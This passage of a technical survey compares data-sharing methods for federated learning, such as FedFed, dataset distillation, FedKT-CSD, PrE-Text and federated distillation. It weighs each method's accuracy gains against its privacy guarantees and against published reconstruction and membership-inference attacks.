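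InstaHide's inventors published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Later the same year, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips. Then they trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private image, and used it to group the encodings by source. Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, mixed with different images and weights each time. This gave them a large set of noisy linear equations, which they solved for the private images.

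Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. An attacker who knows which public images the client used can usually recover the private image from a single encoding.

This attack does not directly apply to FedMix, because a FedMix client puts each image into only one average, so the attacker has more unknowns than equations. If a client regrouped its images and sent new averages, the attacker would get the missing equations.

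Carlini and colleagues also proved that, for any encoding of this kind, if a model trained on the encoded data learns anything useful, an attacker can do better than guessing at which of two datasets, differing in a single example, produced the encodings. The advantage can be small, on the order of one divided by the number of examples, and the theorem does not say that attackers can always reconstruct images. But it rules out an encoding that supports training and reveals nothing, so a designer has to show how much an encoding reveals. InstaHide's designers argued that it was secure without proving such a bound, and it was broken in less than a year. Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so an encoding of them has to resist attack for that long.

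### Sharing part of each image

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FedFed*, share only the part of an image that a classifier needs, and add noise to it. They split each image into a part to keep and a part to share, which add up to the original:

1. Over 15 federated rounds, the clients train a generator, a network that tries to copy each image. The shared part is what remains when the copy is subtracted from the original. A classifier trains alongside the generator and has to predict the label from this remainder alone, while a limit keeps the remainder's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) below a fraction ρ of the image's length. The generator therefore learns to copy almost everything except the small details that identify the class.
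2. Each client computes the shared part of every image it holds, adds random Gaussian noise with variance 0.15 to each value, and sends the result to the server with the image's label.
3. The server pools these noisy parts and sends the whole pool to every client.
4. The clients run FedAvg for 1,000 rounds, training on both their own raw images and the pool.

Yang and colleagues tested FedFed on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. FedFed raised FedAvg's accuracy from 79.35% to 92.34% with 10 clients, and from 49.72% to 84.06% with 100. Pooled training reached 95.48%. SCAFFOLD, the best of the algorithms that shared no data, reached 83.67% with 10 clients and 52.76% with 100, so none of those algorithms closed the gap to pooled training. On CIFAR-100 with 10 clients, where FedAvg was already closer to pooled training, FedFed added less than two points.

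*FedXDS* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with a smaller network and 200 rounds. FedFed raised accuracy from 72.90% to 82.58% with 10 clients and from 60.94% to 78.87% with 100. These gains are smaller than in the original comparison but still large, even though the paper was promoting a rival method.

The gains also require sharing a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues gave each client a few thousand images, whereas FedFed gives every client an altered version of every image in the federation. For CIFAR-10, this shared pool takes up 586 MB, about as much as fourteen copies of the classifier.

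Yang and colleagues ran two kinds of attack. In the first, the server or a client tried to reconstruct images from the pool. Without noise, the shared parts leaked private content, but with noise, neither attacker recovered the originals. The second attack was membership inference, using a model trained on the pool. Noise with variance 0.15 on the shared parts protected about as well as noise with variance 0.3 on whole images.

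The membership result is weak evidence of safety because Yang and colleagues report recall, the share of members the attack finds, without the rate of false alarms. An attack that flagged everybody would have perfect recall. Whole images with noise are also a poor standard to match. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek reported in *Supplementary Material FedXDS* (2025) that a network trained to remove noise recovered a great deal from such images. It recovered less from FedFed's shared parts, but still a considerable amount of the original images.

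### What the FedFed guarantee is worth

Yang and colleagues state that the noise makes the shared parts differentially private, and their norm limit and noise level are enough to check how strong the guarantee is. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values, each scaled between 0 and 1. Its norm is therefore at most √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the norm of its shared part is at most 55.4ρ. Replacing one image with another can change the shared part by at most twice that, 110.9ρ, when the two parts point in opposite directions. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.15 ≈ 0.387.

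Let μ be the largest possible movement divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the exact relation between ε and δ is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Yang and colleagues do not give the value of ρ they used, so the table shows several, with δ = 0.00001.

| Limit ρ | Greatest length of the shared part | ε for one image |
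|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | about 160 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | about 530 |

Since ε = 8 already rules out almost nothing, only the first row gives a meaningful bound. But at ρ = 0.001, the shared part would change each value by about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, and the noise would be nearly 400 times stronger than that change. Other clients probably could not learn much from such data.

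Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the real shared parts are much longer. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image similarity, of 31.47 decibels between the originals and the copies that stay at home. That implies an average squared difference of about 0.0007 per value, and so a shared part with a length of about 1.5. Any limit that allows parts of this length gives an ε of about 60 or more. The bound then lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26, which is not a meaningful guarantee. Their formula gives a much smaller ε because it leaves out the constants and the length of the image, which can be as large as 55.

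A large ε does not prove that an attack will work. The noise is about fourteen times stronger per value than the shared part, which hides it from the eye, but an attacker could still detect it. The server and the clients also have the generator, so an attacker who holds a particular photograph can compute its exact shared part and look for it in the pool. For a part of length 1.5, the matching entry would score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average for noise alone. With only one entry to check, the attacker would find about 93% of true matches while wrongly accepting 1% of others. Searching all 5,000 entries with the same label requires a stricter threshold, but would still find about a fifth of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate. These estimates assume that different images have unrelated shared parts, which is not quite true. Yang and colleagues did not test this simple attack.

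The ε also covers only the noisy parts, and clients reveal information in three other ways:

- They train the generator on raw images for 15 rounds and send those updates without noise.
- They send every label without noise, so the server learns each client's exact class counts.
- They train the final model on raw images for 1,000 rounds and again send ordinary updates.

An attacker who can reconstruct images from updates does not need the pool. Protecting the whole procedure would require noise in both training phases and on the labels, and Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures do not include the effect of this noise.

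Hoefler and colleagues' own method, FedXDS, does not train a generator. A model from a short warm-up phase scores how much each pixel contributes to its prediction. The client then blanks out the low-scoring pixels, adds noise to the rest and shares the result. In their tests, FedXDS did slightly better than FedFed, with 83.46% for 10 clients and 80.27% for 100.

Its guarantee is metric differential privacy, which bounds the privacy loss by ε times the distance between two images, so the guarantee weakens as the images become more different. At the usual setting of ε = 20, two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in every value are 5.5 apart, so the bound is about 110. The proof also assumes that the client blanks out the same pixels in both images, but the choice of pixels depends on the image. A tiny change to the image can alter which pixels are kept, so the shared version may change much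 more than the proof allows.

### Noise images as a common reference

*Virtual Homogeneity Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which inspired FedFed, shares images made without anyone's data. The server produces images of pure noise from an untrained image generator, with a different kind of noise for each class. Every client gets the same images at the start and trains on them together with its own data. Because the images do not depend on any client's data, they reveal nothing about any client, though the clients' ordinary updates stay as exposed as in FedAvg.

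The noise images give the clients a common reference. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and its last layer uses them to pick a class. When clients have uneven data, two of them can end up with very different features for the same kind of image, which makes their averaged model worse. Tang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the features of each client's cat images, for example, towards those of the noise images paired with cats. Since all the clients have the same noise images, their features for cats become more alike.

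With 10 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, this raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.98% to 87.82%. Tang and colleagues then varied the method to find the source of the gain. Training on the noise without the penalty gave 86.50%, and keeping the penalty but using simple Gaussian noise enlarged to image size gave 87.01%. Real photographs from another collection did worse, at 84.05%, perhaps because their classes are harder to tell apart. Training the model on noise first and then running ordinary FedAvg gave only 80.38%. The clients therefore seem to benefit from having the same easily separated classes throughout training, whatever the images show.

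Yang and colleagues used the same network and divided the data in the same ways, and their FedAvg results are close to Tang and colleagues', so the two methods can be compared:

| Division of CIFAR-10 | FedAvg in each paper (%) | With noise images (%) | With FedFed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, α = 0.1 | 79.98 and 79.35 | 87.82 | 92.34 |
| 10 clients, α = 0.05 | 69.02 and 69.36 | 79.23 | 90.02 |
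| 100 clients, α = 0.1 | 49.61 and 49.72 | 70.20 | 84.06 |
| 10 clients, two classes each | 41.74 and 42.54 | 71.88 | 89.23 |
| 10 clients, 99% of each client's data in one class | 38.33 and 39.53 | 50.29 | 90.29 |

At α = 0.1, noise images gave about three fifths of FedFed's improvement, with both 10 and 100 clients. A federation that adopts FedFed instead exposes an altered copy of all its data to gain the remaining two fifths. In the last row, where each client has 4,950 images of one class and five or six of each of the others, noise images gave only about a quarter of the improvement. They can make the clients' features more alike, but a client with five images of trucks can't learn from them what other trucks look like.

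## Sharing synthetic or distilled data

Clients can share artificial data in place of their original data. They make it either by training a generator on the originals or by distilling them into a few artificial examples. Artificial images computed from real truck images, unlike images of pure noise, can show a client what a truck looks like.

### Making and pooling the stand-ins

A generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling its training data. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. A client can share the trained generator or examples sampled from it.

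Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, skips the generator and adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images directly, so that a model trained on them behaves much like a model trained on the full dataset. One version, gradient matching, works as follows:

1. The client starts with a fixed number of images per class, either random noise or copies of real images.
2. It computes the gradient that a network gets from a batch of real images, and the gradient the same network gets from the artificial ones.
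3. It changes the artificial pixels to bring the second gradient closer to the first.
4. It repeats this with the network at many points of its training.

Gradient matching makes artificial images that update a model in roughly the same way as the real data. Distribution matching takes less computation and compares the images' average features instead of gradients, while trajectory matching compares the weights that networks reach after several training steps. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) reports that distribution matching reaches just over 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class. Newer methods do much better with larger sets. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites one that condensed CIFAR-10 to 10,000 images and reached 85.5%, slightly above the 84.8% that the same model reached on the 50,000 originals.

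If every client sends synthetic or distilled examples of the classes it holds, the pool covers every class even when no client does. The server can send the pool to the clients, who mix it into their own data as they would raw shared examples. The server can also train the global model directly on the pool, which avoids client drift because each step uses all the classes. Some methods do this in a single round of communication.

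Making the stand-ins separately on each client can work poorly when clients hold few classes, though. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) compared five one-round methods on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, split among 20 clients. The best reached 57.24% accuracy at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 but only 35.82% when each client held two classes, because models trained on so few classes are heavily biased.

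Distillation can also make clients less alike. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Virtual Learning on Heterogeneous Data with Local-global Distillation*, treated two collections of digits as two clients and plotted their images' features, which overlapped less after distillation. The evidence is a single plot rather than a measurement, but it led them to a design in which clients train on their own distilled sets without sharing them. The server builds a common reference set from the clients' averaged gradients. They called sharing locally distilled data "a dangerous move", even though it withstood the attacks known at the time.

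### Why synthetic does not mean private

Synthetic data can still reveal the real data used to train the generator. A generator is trained to produce samples that resemble its training data, so it can do well by copying that data. If a hospital has only a dozen scans of a rare tumour, the generator has little else to learn from and may reproduce them. Dong and colleagues note that GAN-generated faces are easy to match with training photographs of the same person.

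Their experiments also show that what leaks depends on what the attacker can see. When they trained a classifier on a GAN's images and let an attacker query only the classifier, membership inference did no better than guessing. An attacker who had the images could still infer membership. In a federation that shares synthetic data, the server has the images, and often the other clients do too.

Distilled images are computed even more directly from the records. In the simplest case that Dong and colleagues analyse, with a linear feature extractor and one artificial image per class, the best distilled image is the average of the client's images in that class. FedMix also shares averages, and distilled images have the same weakness. If the class contains only one patient's scan, the "synthetic" image is that scan.

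### The dispute over "privacy for free"

Dong and colleagues nevertheless argued that distillation protects privacy without added drawbacks, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They had an attacker guess which CIFAR-10 images had been used, directly or through distillation, to train each model. The attacker's advantage is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect guessing. It was 92.8% for a model trained on a random 1% of the private images, and 1.06% (± 1.20) for a model trained on a set of the same size distilled from the private images, starting from noise.

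They also proved that removing one of n private records changes the distribution of the final model by an amount of order m/n, where m is the number of distilled images. They then compared distillation with generators that have a differential privacy guarantee. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a model trained on distilled data reached 85.1% accuracy at what they called an empirical ε of 2.3. The best private generator reached 70.9% at ε = 10.

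They conceded one leak, which occurs when distillation starts from copies of real images. An attacker can then recognise those images, with an advantage of 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on FashionMNIST.

Later that year, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, rejected each part of the argument. They first pointed out that the 92.8% for the random subset and the 1.06% for distillation came from different tests. Dong and colleagues attacked the distilled data using images of which half were private, but attacked the random subset using images of which half were in the 1% subset, which is much easier. If the random subset is given the same test as the distilled data, the attacker can recognise only the few images in the subset and has to guess about the rest, so the advantage can't exceed about 2%. Carlini and colleagues ran this test and got 1.6%. Distillation's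 1.06% is not a statistically significant improvement over training on a random 1% of the data.

Models trained on the distilled data were also much less accurate, reaching 59% on CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary models exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues compared this with DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise at every step. Earlier work had reached 64% with DP-SGD at ε = 2. On the same small network that Dong and colleagues used, DP-SGD reached 61% at ε = 8, with an attack advantage of 2.8%, which is within the margin of error of distillation's attack advantage.

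They also trained that network with so little noise that ε exceeded 5,000. It reached 77%, and the attacker's advantage was still only 3.0%. The attacker's advantage is a poor measure of privacy because it hardly changes between ε = 8 and ε = 5,000.

The empirical ε has a similar problem. If an attack correctly flags a fraction TPR of members and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of non-members, then ε must be at least ln(TPR/FPR), ignoring δ. This is a lower bound on the leak, since a better attack could find more, but Dong and colleagues used it as a guarantee. They did say that it was not equivalent to a real ε and covered only attackers who query the model. Carlini and colleagues added that a single point from a single attack could be due to chance, and that similar earlier work had required 95% confidence.

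The proof covers distribution matching with a linear feature extractor. Carlini and colleagues wrote out what the method does in that case. If s′ are the starting images and x the private ones, each distilled image is

s = s′ − (average of all s′) + (average of all x).

Distillation only shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the private data. If the starting images are a random sample of the private data, the two averages are already nearly equal, so the output is almost identical to the private images and is not private. If the starting images are noise, the output is noise with a shifted average, and a model would learn almost nothing more from it than from the original noise.

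The proof also assumes that training picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's total error rises. This is a well-known differentially private procedure, so the proof assumes most of what it is meant to show.

### How a safe average hides exposed records

Carlini and colleagues gave an example of how an average can mislead. Suppose an attacker can recognise every member in one identifiable tenth of a dataset and tosses a coin for everyone else. The attacker finds 55% of members and wrongly flags 45% of non-members. This gives an empirical ε of about 0.2, which looks very safe even though the people in that tenth have no privacy.

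They then built such a case for distillation. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, cutting one class to a single image in the first and to two images in the second. They distilled both versions many times with random initialisation and had an attacker guess which version each resulting model came from. The attacker was right every time. Differential privacy would require the two versions to give nearly indistinguishable results, because they differ by one image. Federations commonly include clients with only one or two examples of a class, and those examples may be the records that most need protection.

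Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested the most exposed records. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, which a model can only learn by memorising the images. For each method they trained 32 models, with each of the 500 images in the private data of 16, and ran the strongest available membership attack. The attacker saw only the final model. The score was the share of these images that the attack correctly identified as members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members, so guessing would score 0.1%.

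| What the final model trained on | Test accuracy (%) | Mislabelled images found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private images, no protection | 94.78 | 100 |
| 20,000 private images chosen as the most informative | 92.57 | 72.94 |
| Generated images, labelled by a model trained on private images | 92.09 | 43.38 |
| Images from a diffusion model fine-tuned on private images | 82.64 | 12.65 |
| Distilled images that began as private images | 84.33 | 18.02 |
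| Distilled images that began as noise | 72.52 | 0.24 |
| Distilled images that began as other photographs of the same classes | 80.42 | 0.18 |
| Private images, DP-SGD with more noise | 83.26 | 0.40 |
| Private images, DP-SGD with less noise | 90.36 | 9.31 |

The 18% score in the fifth row is a misleading average. The method in that row, distribution matching, made 10,000 distilled images, using 10,000 of the 50,000 private images as starting points. The attack found 89% of the mislabelled images that served as starting points and 0.16% of the others, so a fifth of the records were almost completely exposed and the rest were close to safe. This confirms the leak that Dong and colleagues had conceded. It also supports their view that the other images leave little trace, at least when each class has thousands of them.

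In the third row, the final model was not trained on any private images. It learned from the predictions that a teacher model, trained on the private data, made on generated images. One generated image looked nothing like a particular private image but triggered nearly the same response in the teacher, which passed on what it had memorised to the final model. Looking different from the private images therefore doesn't show that a synthetic image is safe.

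Membership attacks can miss a leak that is obvious from looking at the images. With trajectory matching that began from private images, the attack found only 1.51% of the mislabelled images, yet the distilled images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Zhao and Zhang's attacker could not see the distilled images, but recipients in a federation could. The diffusion result could also understate the leak. When the model generated images from text prompts alone, the attack did little better than guessing, but prompts don't carry over the wrong labels, so this test could easily miss a memorised photograph.

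Distillation from other photographs came closest to DP-SGD, losing about three points of accuracy and leaking slightly less. But it took about 40 times as long as ordinary training and more than twice as long as DP-SGD, and it does not guarantee privacy against a better attack.

Chen and colleagues tested an attack that uses distilled images. The attacker trains a model on the images and uses how its error falls during training to identify which of 20 combinations of distillation method and network the owner used. This identification was correct about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attacker then trains the same kind of network, which ends up with weights similar to the owner's, and uses the outputs of all its layers to judge whether an image was in the owner's private data.

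The attack found 74.8% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate against one recent method with 1,000 images per class. An older method with 100 images per class leaked far less, and the attack found 3.2% of members in one setting. Distilled sets that were better for training generally leaked more. The attack relied mostly on the model's hidden layers. In a separate comparison, its score dropped from 53.1% to 3.3% when it used only the model's final output. An attacker who holds the distilled set can always train a model on it and read the hidden layers.

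The experiment's design may have raised the attack's scores. Chen and colleagues write that they distilled 80% of CIFAR-10 and took the attack's "member" examples from the other 20%. Their auxiliary data was CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10. If the non-members came from CINIC-10, the attack could have succeeded partly by telling the two datasets apart. They also tried to reconstruct private images, but counted a reconstruction as successful if a classifier put it in the right class, so a generic picture of a cat would count as a successful reconstruction of a private cat photo.

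### Fitting images to noised gradients

Differential privacy can protect stand-ins if the noise goes in before the client makes them. In *FedLAP-DP* (2023), Wang and Kerkouche adapt gradient matching to do this. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of its records, clips each record's gradient to a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the average.
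3. It adjusts a small set of artificial images until their gradient matches the noised one. It then takes a few training steps on these images and repeats the process with new batches.
4. It sends the images to the server.
5. The server trains the global model on everyone's images, but stops once the model has moved a fixed distance, because the images imitate the real gradients only near the starting point.

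The artificial images depend on the private records only through the noised gradients, so by the post-processing property, the client can keep refining the images against the same gradients without further privacy loss. But each new batch of private records uses up more of the privacy budget, at the same rate as in ordinary private training.

Wang and Kerkouche tested this with five clients, each holding two classes, and ten artificial images per class. They used record-level protection and compared the method with FedAvg and FedProx under the same noise.

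| Dataset | ε | FedAvg with DP (%) | FedProx with DP (%) | FedLAP-DP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.79 | 45.25 | 54.58 | 60.72 |
| MNIST | 10.18 | 86.99 | 88.75 | 87.77 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.79 | 50.11 | 54.57 | 59.85 |
| FashionMNIST | 10.18 | 72.78 | 71.67 | 73.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.79 | 17.11 | 19.40 | 21.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.18 | 31.15 | 35.04 | 36.09 |

The lower ε is the privacy loss from the first round, when FedLAP-DP's lead is largest. By ε = 10 the lead has almost disappeared, and on CIFAR-10 all three methods are far below the 70–75% that FedLAP-DP and FedAvg reach without noise. Imitation also loses information. When Wang and Kerkouche gave each client an even mix of classes, FedLAP-DP's accuracy without noise dropped from 71.91% to 62.52% on CIFAR-10, while FedAvg's stayed at about 73.5%. FedLAP-DP clients also needed 2.5 minutes per round instead of half a minute.

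### Generating images from a few noised numbers

FedKT-CSD, which Hoefler and colleagues propose in their 2026 comparison, is much more accurate at a similar ε because it adds noise to far fewer numbers. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns the list back into an image. The autoencoder is trained on public data and stays fixed.

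1. Each client compresses every image to 128 numbers and shrinks any list longer than a set length R.
2. For each class, it adds up its lists, adds up the products of every pair of numbers in each list, and counts its images.
3. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, gives the server the totals over all clients without revealing any client's share.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise to the first two totals. From them it works out each class's average list and how the numbers vary together.
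5. It draws new lists from a normal distribution with that average and variation, turns them into images, and trains a classifier on those.

The totals are the same however the images are divided among the clients, so an uneven split has no effect. On ImageNette at ε = 10, accuracy was 62.23% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and 62.46% when each client held two classes. It was still about 61% with 1,000 clients. Diffusion models fine-tuned with DP-SGD reached 58.37% on the pooled data but 22.18% when 20 clients each trained their own model, because each client had too little data to outweigh the noise.

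Most of the advantage over noised gradients comes from adding noise to fewer numbers. Gaussian noise of equal strength on each of d numbers has a total length of about √d times that strength. Clipping limits each record's contribution to the same maximum length regardless of d, so a larger d means more noise for the same signal. The factor √d is about 11 for 128 numbers, 564 for FedLAP-DP's network of 317,706 weights, and more than 3,300 for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18.

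Hoefler and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed the length of the list. With 512 numbers per image, accuracy on ImageNette fell from about 61% to 38.77%. With 32 numbers, accuracy was 53.02%, because a list that short leaves out too much of the image.

By their formula, with the suggested R of about 34 and ε = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 62 on each number in the summed lists and about 2,100 on each summed product. ImageNette has about 950 images per class, so the noise on each average is about 0.07, which is small compared with the spread of about 1 assumed in their rule for choosing R. The noise on each variance and covariance is about 2.2, more than twice a variance of 1, so probably mostly the class averages survive. At ε = 1, all the noise is eight times as large.

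Accuracy on ImageNette follows this pattern. It is about 25% at ε = 1, climbs steeply between 3 and 5, and reaches about 62% at ε = 10, compared with 65% without noise. On CIFAR-10, FedKT-CSD reaches 73.80% at ε = 10, about twice FedLAP-DP's figure. In Yang and colleagues' FedFed experiments, FedAvg without noise reached about 79% with 10 clients and 50% with 100. These numbers come from different set-ups, and FedKT-CSD uses a public autoencoder that gives it knowledge of images the other methods lack.

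The membership attack on FedKT-CSD scored an AUC of 0.501, where 0.5 is random guessing. AUC is an average, so this score would be weak evidence of privacy without the method's differential privacy guarantee. That guarantee is stronger than its ε of 10 suggests. The method releases its totals once, with Gaussian noise of known strength, so anyone can calculate the exact limit on an attacker's success. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 22% of members.

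The protection treats class labels as public, so it hides which scan a patient contributed but not that the patient belongs to the class. If the class is a diagnosis, membership may be what needs to stay private. Hoefler and colleagues describe a version that also hides class membership by adding noise to the counts, but they have not tested its accuracy.

The server also sees the exact totals before it adds the noise, so an honest-but-curious server can keep them. If only one patient in the federation has a disease, the total for that disease is that patient's list, and the public decoder turns it back into an approximation of the scan. Clients could hide the exact totals from the server by each adding part of the noise before secure aggregation, which the paper leaves to future work.

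### Text that clients score

For text, clients can avoid sending anything derived from the content of a message except votes. In *PrE-Text* (2024), Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues have a language model write the examples, and use the private data only to choose among them:

1. The server sends clients a set of candidate texts in the form of embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
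2. Each client finds the candidates closest to its own private texts and votes for them.
3. The server receives the vote totals with noise added.
4. The language model writes variations on the winners, and the clients vote again.

Noise is added to one vote count per candidate, regardless of the language model's size. Suppose 100,000 phones each cast one vote per round among 1,000 candidates. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each phone, ten rounds of voting need noise with a standard deviation of about 12 on each count. The average candidate gets 100 votes, so one with 300 stands out. The protection is client-level because each phone gets one vote no matter how many messages it holds. But a client with unusual data gains little, since its single vote can't outweigh the noise.

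Hou and colleagues report that small language models trained on the resulting text did better than models trained on the devices, at ε = 1.29 and ε = 7.58, with about a hundredth of the communication per round. POPri, a 2025 successor, also uses clients' noised scores to train the language model itself. It pairs higher-scoring texts with lower-scoring ones and trains the model to favor the higher-scoring text. This helps with a limit of PrE-Text, where voting can only select from text the model can already generate. Both methods need a capable language model on the server, and Hoefler and colleagues caution that such approaches can require a lot of computation or weaken privacy.

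## Exchanging predictions on a public dataset

Clients can share their models' predictions instead of any data. All clients run their models on the same public images, and each then trains on the group's average prediction. A client with only cats gets photographs of trucks from the public dataset, and the label "truck" from clients that have trucks of their own. The method is called federated distillation, after knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). A typical round goes like this:

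1. Each client trains its model on its own data.
2. The server picks a few thousand public images, and each client's model scores every image for every class.
3. The clients send these scores to the server, which averages them image by image.
4. The server returns the averages, and each client trains its model to reproduce them on the same images.

Clients don't share weights, so each can use its own network architecture. The traffic depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network. In *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2020), the method needed 4 MB per round for 100 clients, compared with 1.1 GB for FedAvg.

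Exchanging predictions depends on the public images when the data is uneven. In an older version without them, each client shares only its model's average prediction for each class of its own images. Itahara and colleagues got 19.6% accuracy with this version on MNIST with two classes per client, compared with 19.4% for a client training alone and 98.7% for FedAvg. A client with only 1s and 7s already has labels for them, so other clients' average predictions for those digits add almost nothing.

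### FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus

The three best-known methods differ mainly in whether the public images need labels and in how the server averages the clients' predictions. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) assumes a large labelled public dataset. Each client trains on this dataset, then on its private data, and then joins rounds in which the clients exchange predictions on 5,000 random public images. In the hardest test, ten clients had to sort animals and objects into broad groups after seeing only one kind from each group. For example, a client that had seen wolves but no other large carnivores had to classify lions as large carnivores. Across all tests, collaboration improved accuracy by about 20% on average, to within a few points of the accuracy the same networks reached when trained on pooled data.

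DS-FL, by Itahara and colleagues, uses unlabelled public images. They found that plain averaging gives very vague labels when data is uneven, because most clients can't reliably classify any given image. To sharpen the average, the server divides each probability by 0.1, which exaggerates the differences, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and rescales the results to add up to one. With ten classes, an average of 40% for "truck" and 6.7% for each other class becomes 76% for "truck". But an average of 20% for "truck" rises only to 25%, so sharpening helps little when few clients can recognise the class.

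On Fashion-MNIST, with two classes per client, DS-FL reached 79.0% accuracy with sharpening and 65.3% without it, compared with 76.3% for FedAvg. On a set of film reviews, DS-FL was nearly five points behind FedAvg. In all these tests, the public and private examples came from the same collection. Accuracy fell when Itahara and colleagues mixed clothing images into a public set of digits.

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed to resist clients that send false predictions. Before averaging the predictions for each public image, the server discards those furthest from the rest. With 15 attackers among 31 clients, the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. FedAvg was more accurate without attackers, at 88.4%, but a single attacker reduced its accuracy to 11.3%.

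### How much accuracy it recovers

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, ran all three methods with 40,000 CIFAR-10 images divided among ten clients. The public dataset was either 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images or 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

| Public images | Dirichlet parameter α | Training alone (%) | FedMD (%) | DS-FL (%) | Cronus (%) |
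|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.59 | 76.61 | 71.31 | 70.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 46.06 | 75.38 | 68.45 | 67.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 22.75 | 60.55 | 45.01 | 42.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 53.24 | 72.34 | 69.54 | 68.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 23.31 | 49.89 | 43.55 | 43.43 |

With very uneven data (α = 0.1), collaboration roughly doubles accuracy or more. But FedMD's rise from 22.75% to 60.55% is probably due in large part to the public labels. Clients that trained alone do not seem to have used the public images, while FedMD's clients first trained on 10,000 labelled photographs from the same classes as the test data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a smaller network reached about 60% after training on 4,000 such photographs alone. When the public images came from CIFAR-100, FedMD lost more than ten points, while DS-FL, which never uses public labels, lost less than two.

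Sharing predictions also seems to recover less accuracy than ordinary averaging. In Yang and colleagues' FedFed experiments, which also used ResNet-18, ten clients and α = 0.1, FedAvg reached about 79% accuracy, though the two research groups trained for different lengths of time. Shao and colleagues warn that this kind of sharing may perform poorly on highly non-IID data.

### Class shares from harmless images

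Each client's predictions depend on its private data, even though the public images contain nothing private. Shi and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which cats and trucks were overrepresented, then ran it on 500 photographs of horses. On average, it gave "horse" a probability of 57%, "cat" 22% and "truck" 7%. When a model has low confidence about an image, its predictions lean towards the classes that were most common in its training data.

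The server can measure this lean by averaging a client's predictions over a set D of public images with equal numbers from each class:

estimated class shares = (1/|D|) · Σ softmax(z(x)), summed over the images x in D,

where z(x) is the list of scores that the client's model gives image x. A client with only cats will have a model that labels everything "cat", so the average gives its class shares exactly. A perfect classifier would reveal nothing, because its average would be 10% for each class whatever its training data. The attack therefore works because the clients' models make mistakes, and models trained on uneven data make many.

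Shi and colleagues averaged the estimates over ten rounds and compared them with the true shares using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and higher for worse estimates. For DS-FL on CIFAR-10 with α = 1, the attack's divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.66 for random guesses. At α = 0.1, it was 0.11, compared with 1.93 for random guesses.

Random guessing is a weak baseline when the classes are nearly balanced. At α = 10 the attack scored 0.01 and random guesses scored 0.42, but an attacker who assumed ten equal classes would score about 0.05. At α = 1 the same assumption would score about 0.5, so the attack does reveal a lot in that case.

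The server can do all of this without breaking the protocol, because it receives each client's predictions during training and normally chooses the public images.

### Testing whether a client holds a record

If the server chooses the images, it can also test whether a hospital trained on a particular patient's scan that it already has. It adds the scan to the public images and checks how confidently the hospital's model predicts the right diagnosis. High confidence alone proves little, since the scan may be easy to classify, so the server also needs to know how confident the model would be if it had never seen the scan.

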